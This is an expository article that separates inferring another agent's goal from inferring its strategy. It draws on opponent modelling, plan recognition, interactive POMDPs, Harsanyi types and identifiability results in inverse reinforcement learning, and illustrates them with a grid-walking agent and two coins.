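# Inferring another agent's goal and inferring its strategy: why the two lead to different models

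## Two questions to ask about an agent you are watching

In artificial intelligence and game theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program or a human driver. Agents usually share their surroundings with other agents. A self-driving car has to allow for pedestrians, and a negotiator reaches a deal sooner with some idea of the other side's limits. Much research therefore studies how one agent can build a model of another by watching it.

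The result is usually called an opponent model. The name comes from early work on chess and similar games, but researchers also use it for models of partners and bystanders. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) treats such a model as a function that takes part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the observed agent, such as its next action, its goal, or whether its play is "defensive" or "aggressive".

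A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about. A strategy, often called a policy in the literature, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. An observer can describe this rule without any view on its purpose. Goal inference means estimating the goal from the agent's behaviour, and strategy inference means estimating the rule from the same behaviour.

### A walker and two coins

A walker starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four grid. A red coin lies three cells to the east and a blue coin three cells to the north. On each turn the walker moves one cell north, south, east or west, and it cannot leave the grid. It takes two steps east.

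| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (north) | blue coin | | | |
| Row 3 | | | | |
| Row 2 | | | | |
| Row 1 (south) | start | | walker after two steps | red coin |

Two observers have watched this. One asks which coin the walker wants, and the answer will be a colour, or a probability for each colour. The other asks how the walker moves from each cell, and the answer is a table giving the probability that it goes north, south, east or west from every cell. Asking about the coins assumes that the walker wants one of them, but the table describes only movement and could apply equally well to a clockwork toy.

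*Understanding Human Action*, a paper by Schmidt from the mid-1970s, explains what this assumption adds. One report might say that a person did something, and that the result made a later action possible. A second might add that the person did the first thing *in order to* do the later one. The second report entails the first, but not the reverse, because it also credits the person with a belief about where the action would lead. If the first report were enough, Schmidt remarks, "our jails would be much fuller." Similarly, saying that the walker went east to reach the red coin claims more than saying that two steps east have brought it next to the coin.

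### States, rewards and strategies

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) introduces most of this vocabulary with grids much like the walker's.

The state is a full description of the environment at one moment. For the walker, that means the cell it stands in and the coins left on the grid. An action changes the state. An agent may see all of the state or only part of it, and its history is the sequence of its observations so far. A strategy gives the probability of each action given the current state or, when a single observation doesn't give enough information, given the history.

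A reward is a number that an agent receives after taking an action in a state, and the reward function is the rule that sets those numbers. The agent tries to make its total reward large over time. Researchers usually express a goal as a reward function. For example, a walker that wants the red coin might earn 1 for stepping onto the coin's cell and 0 for anything else. Small changes in the rule can change the goal a lot. In one of the textbook's examples, three robots gather items on a grid, and some items need several robots at once. If every robot earns a reward whenever any of them collects an item, they share the same goal. If only the robots that helped collect the item earn the reward, they still have to cooperate on items that need several robots, but they also have reason to race each other to the rest.

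Observers are rarely certain, so they commonly use Bayesian updating to weigh partial evidence. The observer starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results to total 1. For example, suppose a card player is either bold, raising in 80 per cent of hands, or cautious, raising in 20 per cent, and the observer starts with even odds. After one raise, the probability that the player is bold is 0.8, and after a second it is about 0.94.

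The arithmetic is the same whether the hypotheses are goals or strategies, but goals require an extra assumption. A strategy already specifies how likely each action is. The hypothesis "the walker wants the blue coin" doesn't include these probabilities, so the observer must assume how an agent with that goal would move before it can judge whether two steps east support the hypothesis. This assumed procedure, which turns a goal and some beliefs into actions, is called a planner.

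### Why an agent needs a model of the others

A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most reward on average, given everyone else's strategies. Albrecht and colleagues give an example from rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent has played rock once and paper three times. An agent that models the opponent's strategy on those frequencies expects rock a quarter of the time and paper three quarters. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the agent can expect an average of −0.75 from rock, 0.25 from paper and 0.5 from scissors. Scissors is therefore the best response to this model, but it may not be the best response to the actual opponent, because a model based on only four rounds may be inaccurate.

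Can an agent do without the model? Sometimes it can, and He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out when. The outcome of an agent's action depends on what everybody else does at the same moment. If the others follow fixed strategies that depend only on the state, the agent can average over their actions:

T(s, a, s′) = Σₒ π(o | s) · T(s, a, o, s′)

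On the right, T(s, a, o, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent does a and the others do o, and π(o | s) is the probability that the others do o in state s. The others' actions don't appear on the left because they are now treated as a fixed part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent learning methods suffice.

Problems start when π changes. Players disguise their plans early in a game, defend when they are ahead and attack when they are behind. They also learn. He and colleagues tested this with a small soccer game on a six-by-nine grid, in which the opponent randomly chose to attack or defend in each game. Against the attacking version, an agent trained only on that version averaged a reward of 0.897, where a goal is worth one point, while an agent trained only on the defensive version averaged −0.272. An agent trained on both, which treated the opponent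 as part of the world, averaged 0.811. Adding a component that modelled the opponent raised the average to 0.870 or 0.875, depending on the design. All five agents scored about the same against the defensive version, so modelling the opponent helped only against the attacking one.

An agent can also avoid modelling its opponent by assuming the worst. Under the minimax principle, it prepares for an opponent that always makes the most damaging reply, which was the dominant approach in chess programs for a long time. This is safe, but it can miss gains against weaker opponents. Albrecht and colleagues describe a soccer experiment in which a minimax learner developed robust play, but an agent that learned from its own games did better against a hand-built opponent with weaknesses, because the minimax learner had prepared for a stronger player.

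### Where the two questions came from

The best-known ancestor of strategy inference is fictitious play, which George Brown described in a 1949 RAND report and published in 1951. Berger (2005) recounts in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown wanted an algorithm for finding the value of a zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss. In each round, a player tallies the opponent's past moves, takes the share of each move as the probability that the opponent will play it next, and plays a best response. Brown had the players update in turn, but nearly all later work has them update at the same time. Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the tallies approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In 1964 Shapley produced a three-by-three game in which they never settle. A player doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs,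 because the tally uses only past moves.

Goal inference grew out of attempts to understand people. In *The plan recognition problem*, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) argued that to understand an action is to infer the actor's goal and fit the action into a plan. They presented a system called BELIEVER as a psychological theory of how human observers do this. Dialogue systems soon needed the same ability. In an example from Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), a customer asks a store clerk "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them. Perrault and Allen tested their account with a program that simulated an information clerk at a railway station. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, described plan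 recognition as the inverse of planning, because it works back from actions to the plan behind them. Someone who gets a gun may be going hunting or may be about to rob a bank. If the same person then goes to a bank, an observer following Kautz's theory concludes that it is a robbery, because one plan covers both actions. A hunter with a cheque to cash would look exactly the same, and the observer can rule this out only by assuming that the actions belong together unless there is reason to think otherwise. Kautz also distinguished "intended" recognition, where the agent arranges its behaviour so that others will understand it, as the customer does, from "keyhole" recognition, where the observer can't count on such help.

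In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn strategies from reward, *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) states the contrast explicitly. An earlier network by He and colleagues has one part that evaluates the agent's own actions and another that condenses features of the opponent's past behaviour into a vector of numbers, which they described as inferring the opponent's strategy. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues considered their own work similar, but they "do not aim to infer other agents' strategies" and estimate goals instead. Their agent has a network that picks its own actions for a given goal. To interpret another player, it runs that network from the player's position and adjusts the assumed goal until the network's choices fit what the player did. In their grid games, this agent outperformed an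 adaptation of He and colleagues' method.

The distinction may be less sharp than that sentence suggests. In its basic form, He and colleagues' network learns from reward alone, so the vector can contain any information about the opponent that helps earn reward, possibly including information about the opponent's goal.

The terms are not settled either. *Theory of mind*, a term from psychology for the ability to infer what others believe and want, now competes with *opponent modelling*. *RevengeBench* (2026) uses "machine theory of mind" for inferring an agent's goals and future actions, and "opponent modelling" for inferring its policy; Albrecht and Stone had called all of this opponent modelling. The question has become practical again because language models now act alongside agents that adapt to them. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated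 hide-and-seek against programmed opponents. They divided the path from observation to reward into steps, in which the player forecasts the opponent's next action from the history, works out a best response to that forecast, and receives a payoff for the action it actually takes. They scored payoff, forecasts and the tracking of the opponent's beliefs separately, since a player can get a high payoff by exploiting how often the opponent makes each move, without knowing what the opponent believes.

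## What counts as a goal and what counts as a strategy

Formally, a strategy is a function π that assigns a probability π(a | h) to every action a after every history h. For any one history, these probabilities add up to 1. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) writes the history as o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ, the agent's alternating observations and actions, ending with its current observation. The function also covers histories that never happen, so a full strategy for the walker includes its move from the north-east corner even if it never goes there.

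A goal is a condition on outcomes, or a reward function that scores them. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), every history either satisfies a given goal ψ or doesn't. The probability that a strategy π achieves the goal from state s is then the total probability of the histories that satisfy it:

Pr(ψ | π, s) = Σ Pr(h | π, s), over all histories h that satisfy ψ

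A walker that wants the red coin succeeds in every history that ends on the coin's cell, whether it went straight there or wandered. This condition does not specify the probability that the walker steps east.

### From a goal to an action

To get action probabilities out of a goal, the observer has to add what the agent believes, what it is able to do, and how it chooses between its options:

π(a | h) = F(a; g, b(h), k, c)

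Here F is the planner, g is the goal, b(h) is what the agent believes after history h, k is the agent's abilities, and c is its choice rule. Abilities include the actions open to the agent and how far ahead it can calculate. A choice rule might be "always take the best action" or "take the best action nine times in ten".

The two kinds of inference now look like this, where the sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to total 1:

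Strategy inference: P(π | data) ∝ P(π) × Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ)

Goal inference: P(g | data) ∝ P(g) × Πₜ F(aₜ; g, b(hₜ), k, c)

The formulas differ only in the last factor, which goal inference has to take from the planner F. The walker's two steps east show how much depends on F. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on the two coins.

| Assumed planner | Chance of the two steps if it wants red | Chance if it wants blue | Resulting probability of red |
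|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes a shortest path | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes a shortest path 90% of the time at each step | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The same, but it believes the coins are in each other's places | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Moves at random | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Every row has the same observations and candidate goals. Only the assumptions about beliefs and choice differ, and they are enough to reverse the answer. Abilities also matter. A walker that can't move north has to step east first whichever coin it wants, so its first step would reveal nothing about its goal.

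*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also separates ability from the pursuit of a goal. It measures where an agent's average result on a task falls between the result of a baseline that makes no use of the agent's capabilities and the result the agent would get by using them fully. If the baseline gets 2 points, full use would get 10 and the agent gets 6, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A weak agent that does its best scores 1 even if it usually fails, so an observer would be wrong to infer from its failures that it doesn't care about the task.

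Researchers often leave F partly unstated. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) identifies 20 common assumptions in work on goal recognition, the branch of AI that infers goals by comparing behaviour with a model of the environment. By default, researchers assume that the observed agent has a single goal that never changes, shares the observer's model of the world and is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. Most also assume that the agent is rational, but some mean that it acts optimally and others only that it is sensitive to costs. They usually judge rationality by the observer's idea of the costs, so an agent that behaves sensibly given its own idea of them can look irrational.

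Strategy inference doesn't use F, but it requires other assumptions. A history can be very long, and the observer has to decide which parts of it the agent responds to. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when the observer doesn't know the relevant factors and can't reconstruct them from the history.

### Intentional and subintentional models

The framework of interactive POMDPs accommodates models of both kinds. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard description of a single agent that must act without seeing the full state of its environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, extended it to several agents. In their version, an agent i has beliefs about the physical state and also about which model describes the other agent, j. A model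 of j has three parts:

mⱼ = ⟨hⱼ, fⱼ, Oⱼ⟩

The history hⱼ contains what j has observed so far, and Oⱼ is the rule by which the environment supplies j's observations. The function fⱼ maps each possible history to probabilities for j's actions, so it is a strategy. Every model has an fⱼ, but the two classes of model differ in where it comes from.

A subintentional model specifies fⱼ without referring to beliefs or preferences. The simplest is the no-information model, in which every action is equally likely. Another subintentional model is fictitious play, in which j is assumed to draw its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution. A finite state controller is more powerful. It has a limited number of internal states, moves between them as it receives observations, and picks each action based on its current state.

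An intentional model derives fⱼ from what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call j's type:

θⱼ = ⟨bⱼ, Aⱼ, Ωⱼ, Tⱼ, Oⱼ, Rⱼ, OCⱼ⟩

The type lists j's belief bⱼ, the actions it can take, the observations it can make, how actions change the state, how states produce observations, its reward function, and its optimality criterion, meaning how it adds up rewards over time. Everything except the belief makes up j's frame. To predict j's actions from its type, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that j is rational and chooses only among the actions that are optimal for its type, each with equal probability. In terms of F, the reward function and optimality criterion specify the goal, bⱼ is the belief, and the rule about optimal actions is the choice rule. The remaining items describe what j can do and see.

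In their running example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent looks only one step ahead and believes the tiger is on the left with probability p. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is better than the −1 for listening only if p is above 0.9. If the agent starts from even odds, one growl from the left raises p to 0.85, so it listens again. A second growl from the left raises p to about 0.97, so it opens the right-hand door. The agent acts differently after the second growl because its belief has changed, while its goal has stayed the same.

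A finite state controller could produce the same behaviour. It would count growls, listen until one side was ahead by two, open the opposite door and start counting again. An observer using this model would predict every move correctly without knowing that finding the tiger is worse than listening, because the controller contains no penalties or rewards.

An intentional model becomes more complicated with two agents because j's beliefs include j's models of i, which can include i's beliefs about j, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit this nesting to a chosen depth. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats others as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and each further level builds on those below. An agent with limited depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

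Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, similarly distinguish two ways of describing a single system. A "device" description gives the system's mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" description gives the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is one or the other, which they call a subjective probability, and illustrate this with an object moving around a grid. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. The growl-counting controller gives some support to this view. "Intentional" and "subintentional" describe the observer's model, and the same agent can have a good model of each kind.

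### Two meanings of "type"

The word "type" comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, used it to model players who don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or finances. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's payoffs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this chain of expectations with a lottery. Before play begins, each player i draws an attribute vector cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ), where aᵢ is what the player privately knows about the payoffs and bᵢ describes its beliefs about the other players. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each player sees only its own result. A player's type is the value of its vector. A firm's type might be low costs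 and good information about its rival.

Harsanyi introduced the strategy separately. A "normalized strategy" sᵢ* is a function that states, for each type, which ordinary strategy the player would use:

sᵢ = sᵢ*(cᵢ)

A low-cost firm might undercut its rival or keep prices high and pocket the difference. Its type doesn't settle which.

Much work in AI uses the word "type" for the whole behaviour. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a "blackbox" program that takes in the history of the interaction and chooses the next action. The observer lists several such programs and gives more weight to those that predicted the observed actions well. The bold and cautious card players described earlier are types in this sense. The paper's formal definition gives each type a payoff function as well as a strategy, but the strategy need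 not be good at earning those payoffs, and the observer judges types by their predicted actions.

In a footnote, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy argue that their usage agrees with Harsanyi's, because his types are parameters of both the payoff and the strategy functions. This holds once sᵢ* is fixed, since each type then has one strategy. But the same type would have a different strategy under a different sᵢ*, so the type alone doesn't determine behaviour. An observer who learns that a firm has low costs still needs a planner, or some other theory of how such firms play, to predict its price, whereas one who identifies the right blackbox programme can just run it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use "type" in Harsanyi's sense, so inferring a type in their framework includes inferring a goal, while in type-based reasoning (the blackbox approach) it means inferring a strategy.

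### How surveys sort the methods

Albrecht and Stone sort methods mainly by what the model predicts. They use "policy reconstruction" for methods that learn an agent's action probabilities from its observed actions, and "plan recognition" for methods that identify its goal and the steps it intends to take. They explain that policy reconstruction and type-based reasoning predict what the agent will do in a given situation, but not the result it is trying to achieve. Plan recognition identifies that result, but its predictions of the next action are often less precise.

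They nevertheless place "utility reconstruction" under policy reconstruction. A utility function, like a reward function, scores outcomes by how much the agent likes them. In work by Carmel and Markovitch that they describe, the observer assumes that an opponent in a game such as checkers looks a certain number of moves ahead for the position with the highest utility. Utility is a weighted sum of features of the position. For each possible search depth, the observer adjusts the weights to reproduce the opponent's moves as closely as possible, and then keeps the combination of depth and weights that fits best. In terms of the planner formula, the weights are the goal g, the search depth belongs to the abilities k, and maximising utility is the choice rule c. The method therefore infers a goal, even though its purpose is to predict moves. Albrecht and Stone point out that a leading method of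 plan recognition relies on a similar assumption of rationality.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) review all of these methods as forms of "intent inference" in *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks*, a survey of how AI agents could communicate over future mobile networks. One group, "policy-based modeling", includes a method that infers only an opponent's strategy, based on how often the opponent takes each action in given conditions. The same group includes the method of Raileanu and colleagues, which infers a goal. Zhang and colleagues reason that capturing an opponent's strategy helps an agent predict its goals. It may, but the observer has to add a planner to infer the goals from the strategy.

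| What the observer does | Albrecht and Stone | Zhang and colleagues | What it infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation | Policy reconstruction | Intent inference (policy-based) | Strategy |
| Compares the agent's actions with a list of ready-made behaviours | Type-based reasoning | Intent inference (hypothesis-based) | Strategy |
| Looks for the reward or utility function that best explains the actions | Policy reconstruction | Intent inference (reward inference) | Goal |
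| Looks for the goal whose plans best fit the actions | Plan recognition | Intent inference (plan recognition as planning) | Goal |

### Borderline cases

Something counts as a strategy if it gives action probabilities by itself, and as a goal if it only sorts or scores outcomes and needs a planner to predict an action. This test settles most awkward cases, though some have both a goal part and a strategy part, and one has neither.

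Suppose a locked gate blocks the walker's way to the red coin, and the walker goes to fetch a key. Having the key is a subgoal, which counts as a goal because it is an outcome and the observer needs a planner to predict how the walker will reach it. It is not the final goal, because the walker would ignore the key if the gate were open. The planner produces the subgoal from the final goal and then works towards it for a while. Masters and Vered reserve "goal recognition" for the final goal, though they note that the task often includes finding the steps. Some systems look for landmarks, which are states or actions that the agent can't avoid on the way to a goal. If the walker can't get around the gate and only one key opens it, holding that key is a landmark.

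"Fetch the key, open the gate, take the coin" is a plan. A plan belongs with strategies because it prescribes actions, but it is usually only part of one. This plan doesn't cover what the walker does if the key is missing. Many plans also leave the order of some steps open, so plan recognition can predict a set of likely actions without predicting the next one. For example, someone making tea can boil the water first or fetch the cup first. Identifying a full plan normally reveals the goal it leads to, but Masters and Vered point out that knowing the goal doesn't always reveal the plan. An observer who knows that the walker wants the red coin may still not know which route it will take.

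A hidden poker card is private information, not a goal or a strategy. In a small game from *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), chance deals one player a king or a jack with equal probability, and the other player always holds a queen. The first player bets $10 or $1, and the second calls or folds. The card isn't the first player's goal, because the player wants to win money with either card. It isn't a strategy either, because a player with a jack can choose whether to bluff. The card is part of the history h that the strategy takes as input, and it enters the planner through the beliefs b(h). Inferring the card requires a model of the strategy. If the first player always bets $10 with a king and does so one time in five with a jack, the probability of a king after a $10 bet is 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues,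 2012) accordingly separates uncertainty about how the game unfolds from uncertainty about the opponent's strategy. The card can still be part of a player's type in Harsanyi's sense, which covers all the private information that matters to the player's decision.

Habits are strategies, including those that once served a goal. Suppose a commuter's office moves across town and she keeps driving to the old building. She originally chose the route to get to work, but now she makes the turns without considering where they lead. An observer who assumed she was planning would conclude that she wants to visit the old building. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) excludes a similar case, a robot on a predefined trajectory, from its definition of an agent because the robot isn't generating its course in pursuit of a goal as it moves. On the broader definition, which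 includes anything that takes in information and chooses actions, the robot is still an agent with a strategy. A single morning's drive wouldn't be enough to show that the commuter has a habit, though, because she may have forgotten about the move. In that case, she still has the goal of getting to work but is wrong about where her office is.

A pursuer that is trying to catch the observer has the goal of being where the observer is. This goal stays the same while the place that satisfies it moves, so the pursuer turns whenever the observer turns and can seem to be only reacting. The corresponding strategy might be "always step towards the observer". A pursuer with the goal might move away for a moment to cut the observer off at a gate, which a pursuer following that rule would never do. The target can also be something in the observer's mind, as when a swindler wants the observer to trust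 him. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow an agent's reward to depend on the models of other agents, although they expect that usually only the physical state will matter.

Some strategies take a goal as an input. *General agents contain world models* (2025) writes such a strategy as π(aₜ | hₜ; ψ), where ψ is the goal, and gives the example of a maintenance robot that must either fix a machine or alert an engineer. ψ counts as a goal because a history can satisfy it or fail to. Fixing ψ gives an ordinary strategy, while the whole function is a planner with beliefs, abilities and a choice rule built in. An observer who has this function can use it to infer goals, as Raileanu and colleagues did, but only by assuming that the observed agent uses the same function. An input such as "aggressive" or "defensive" could be written the same way in the formula, but it only selects a strategy unless it comes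 with a condition on outcomes.

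## Why behaviour alone settles neither the goal nor the strategy

An observer that has chosen a planner can test every candidate goal against the behaviour it has seen. Usually many goals fit, even when the observer has seen a lot of behaviour and the planner is exactly right. The agent's strategy is also partly undetermined, because no observer sees an agent in every situation. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. Most of what researchers know about the identifiability of goals comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that estimates reward functions from behaviour.

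### Many goals fit one strategy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given strategy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let R list the reward of every state. The strategy π is optimal if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under π, P_a holds them for an agent that always does a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ once for every turn the agent has to wait for it. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to π. The inequality therefore means that switching to a for one turn never leads, on average, to a better next state.

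Setting every reward to zero, or to any other constant, satisfies this condition for every strategy. The agent then earns the same whatever it does, so every strategy is optimal.

An observer could simply rule out constant rewards, but plenty of less peculiar alternatives would remain. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which strategy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a larger family, known as potential-based shaping:

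R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, as long as states where the task ends get 0. Along a route, the agent gains γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it a turn later, and these cancel after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any transformation beyond rescaling and shaping can change the best strategy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

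Suppose the walker earns 1 for stepping onto the red coin, which ends the walk, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be the total it can expect from each cell if it heads straight for the coin, which is 0.81 at the start, 0.9 one cell to the east and 1 in the cell next to the coin. After shaping, the first step east earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the step onto the coin earns 1 − 1 = 0. Every step on a shortest path now earns 0, while a step off it loses reward (about 0.15 for going north from the start). A walker with these shaped rewards gets nothing for reaching the coin and is only penalised for detours, but it moves exactly like the first walker, so an observer can't tell which is which however long they watch.

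An agent's mistakes reveal a little more about its goal. Under softmax choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. How often the agent picks a worse action then indicates how much worse it is. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent that always takes the best action reveals only which one is best. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even softmax behaviour cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, or only in how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, since only the average affects the choice. An observer who knows β can determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling them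 would make the agent favour better actions noticeably more.

How much remains open? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked this out for a softmax agent that allows for its own future randomness when it values a state. The rewards that fit its strategy are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

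where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and v can give each state any number. There is thus one free number per state. On the walker's grid, the 16 cells offer 48 moves between them, so a reward function for a walk that never ends has 48 entries. The move probabilities in each cell add up to 1, which leaves 32 independent numbers for the observer to learn from the strategy, and 16 that it can't learn. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

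### Two replies: more environments, and ambiguity that does no harm

Cao and colleagues also showed that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees agents with the same reward function act under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar for this if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

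A second environment can distinguish the two walkers. Suppose the walker penalised for detours has a fixed penalty for each move it attempts in each cell, and a barrier now separates the second and third cells of the bottom row. Trying to move east from the second cell still carries no penalty, so this walker stays there pushing east forever, while the walker that wants the coin goes around the barrier.

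The barrier makes the two walkers behave differently only because the charges depend on the attempted move. If the charges depended on the cell where the walker ends up, standing still would incur a charge of 0.09 a turn, and the second walker would go round the barrier too. No barrier could then make them behave differently, because shaping of this form preserves the best strategies in every environment with the same discount factor.

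But if two rewards lead to the same choices everywhere, an observer who wants to predict choices doesn't need to tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues generalise this into a test of whether the rewards that fit the data differ in ways that matter for the observer's purpose. Most of the ambiguity is harmless when the observer wants an optimal strategy for the same environment, but some of it matters when the environment changes, as in the example of the walker stuck at the barrier.

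Which rewards behaviour can rule out also depends on how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents whose preferences can change as a reward gets closer, like someone who always means to start a diet tomorrow. A "naïve" agent ignores these future changes, while a "sophisticated" one plans around them. The paper defines a separate form of reward shaping for each, and proves that a sophisticated agent's softmax behaviour determines its reward only up to the sophisticated form.

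### When the planner is unknown as well

So far the observer has known how the agent plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer that must infer the planner too. They proved that for any strategy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that strategy, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output the strategy.

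Suppose an observer knows for certain that the walker steps east from each of the first three cells of the bottom row. All of these descriptions fit:

| Description of the walker | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| It wants red and plans well | Takes the route with the highest total | 1 for the red coin |
| It shuns red and plans perversely | Takes the route with the lowest total | −1 for the red coin |
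| It has no goal and always goes east | Goes east whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| It likes going east and never looks ahead | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step east |

Observing the walker in more environments doesn't solve this problem. A barrier would show whether the walker can only go east, but if it took a detour, the observer could write that detour into the planner and keep the reward at zero. The perverse walker, whose planner and reward are both reversed, behaves the same as the walker that wants red in every environment, so no experiment on their movements can tell them apart.

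Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the goalless or perverse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running the planner on the reward gives the strategy, so no such pair can have a description much shorter than the strategy's own. The goalless pair needs only the strategy and a short instruction to ignore the reward, so its description is close to the minimum length. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the perverse walker is about as simple as the sensible one.

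Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts of people are longer. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A planner for a real person would have to include the size of this effect and whatever makes it stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they call its conclusion a conjecture. The results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could design one in which the right answer takes a single character.

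The case against the goalless pair is therefore less secure than the case about the reversed pair, which needs only the minus signs. The reversed pair is also more dangerous. An assistant that believed the walker was acting against its own goal would carry it away from the coin it wanted. The goalless pair contains a strategy but no goal, so an observer that settles on it has only gone back to inferring the strategy.

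Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have got these from observation alone. As Masters and Vered describe, an observer that assumes the agent knows and reasons much as it does can ask what it would itself be trying to achieve by the same actions. Even the much weaker assumption that walkers don't plan perversely rules out the second row of the table.

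### Many strategies fit one goal

Even an observer who knows the goal may not be able to tell which route the walker will take. If the goal were a red coin in the north-east corner, the walker would have 20 equally short routes to it. Skill matters too, because two chess players who both want checkmate play differently if one looks further ahead.

Even when several agents all plan perfectly, their goals may not determine what they do. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. Say they get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Each hunter should then make the choice they expect the other to make. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so knowing exactly what the hunters want still leaves two predictions.

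The observer can avoid these problems by estimating the strategy directly. If the strategy depends only on the current state, it can count:

estimate of π(a | s) = (times the agent did a in s) / (times the agent was in s)

Cao and colleagues note that this estimate converges on the true probability in any state that keeps recurring. For example, if the walker goes north from some cell half the time, the typical error is about 0.05 after 100 visits and 0.005 after 10,000. But even 10,000 visits cannot distinguish a walker that wants the coin from one that loses reward for detours, because the two have identical strategies. More data from the same environment improve the estimate of the strategy, but they don't help with working back from the strategy to a reward.

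The observer has no moves to count in cells that the walker never enters. A walker that always takes the shortest path to the red coin leaves 12 of the 16 cells unvisited. A softmax walker gives every move some probability, so it eventually reaches every cell it can, but any real record of its walks is finite and may miss some of those cells.

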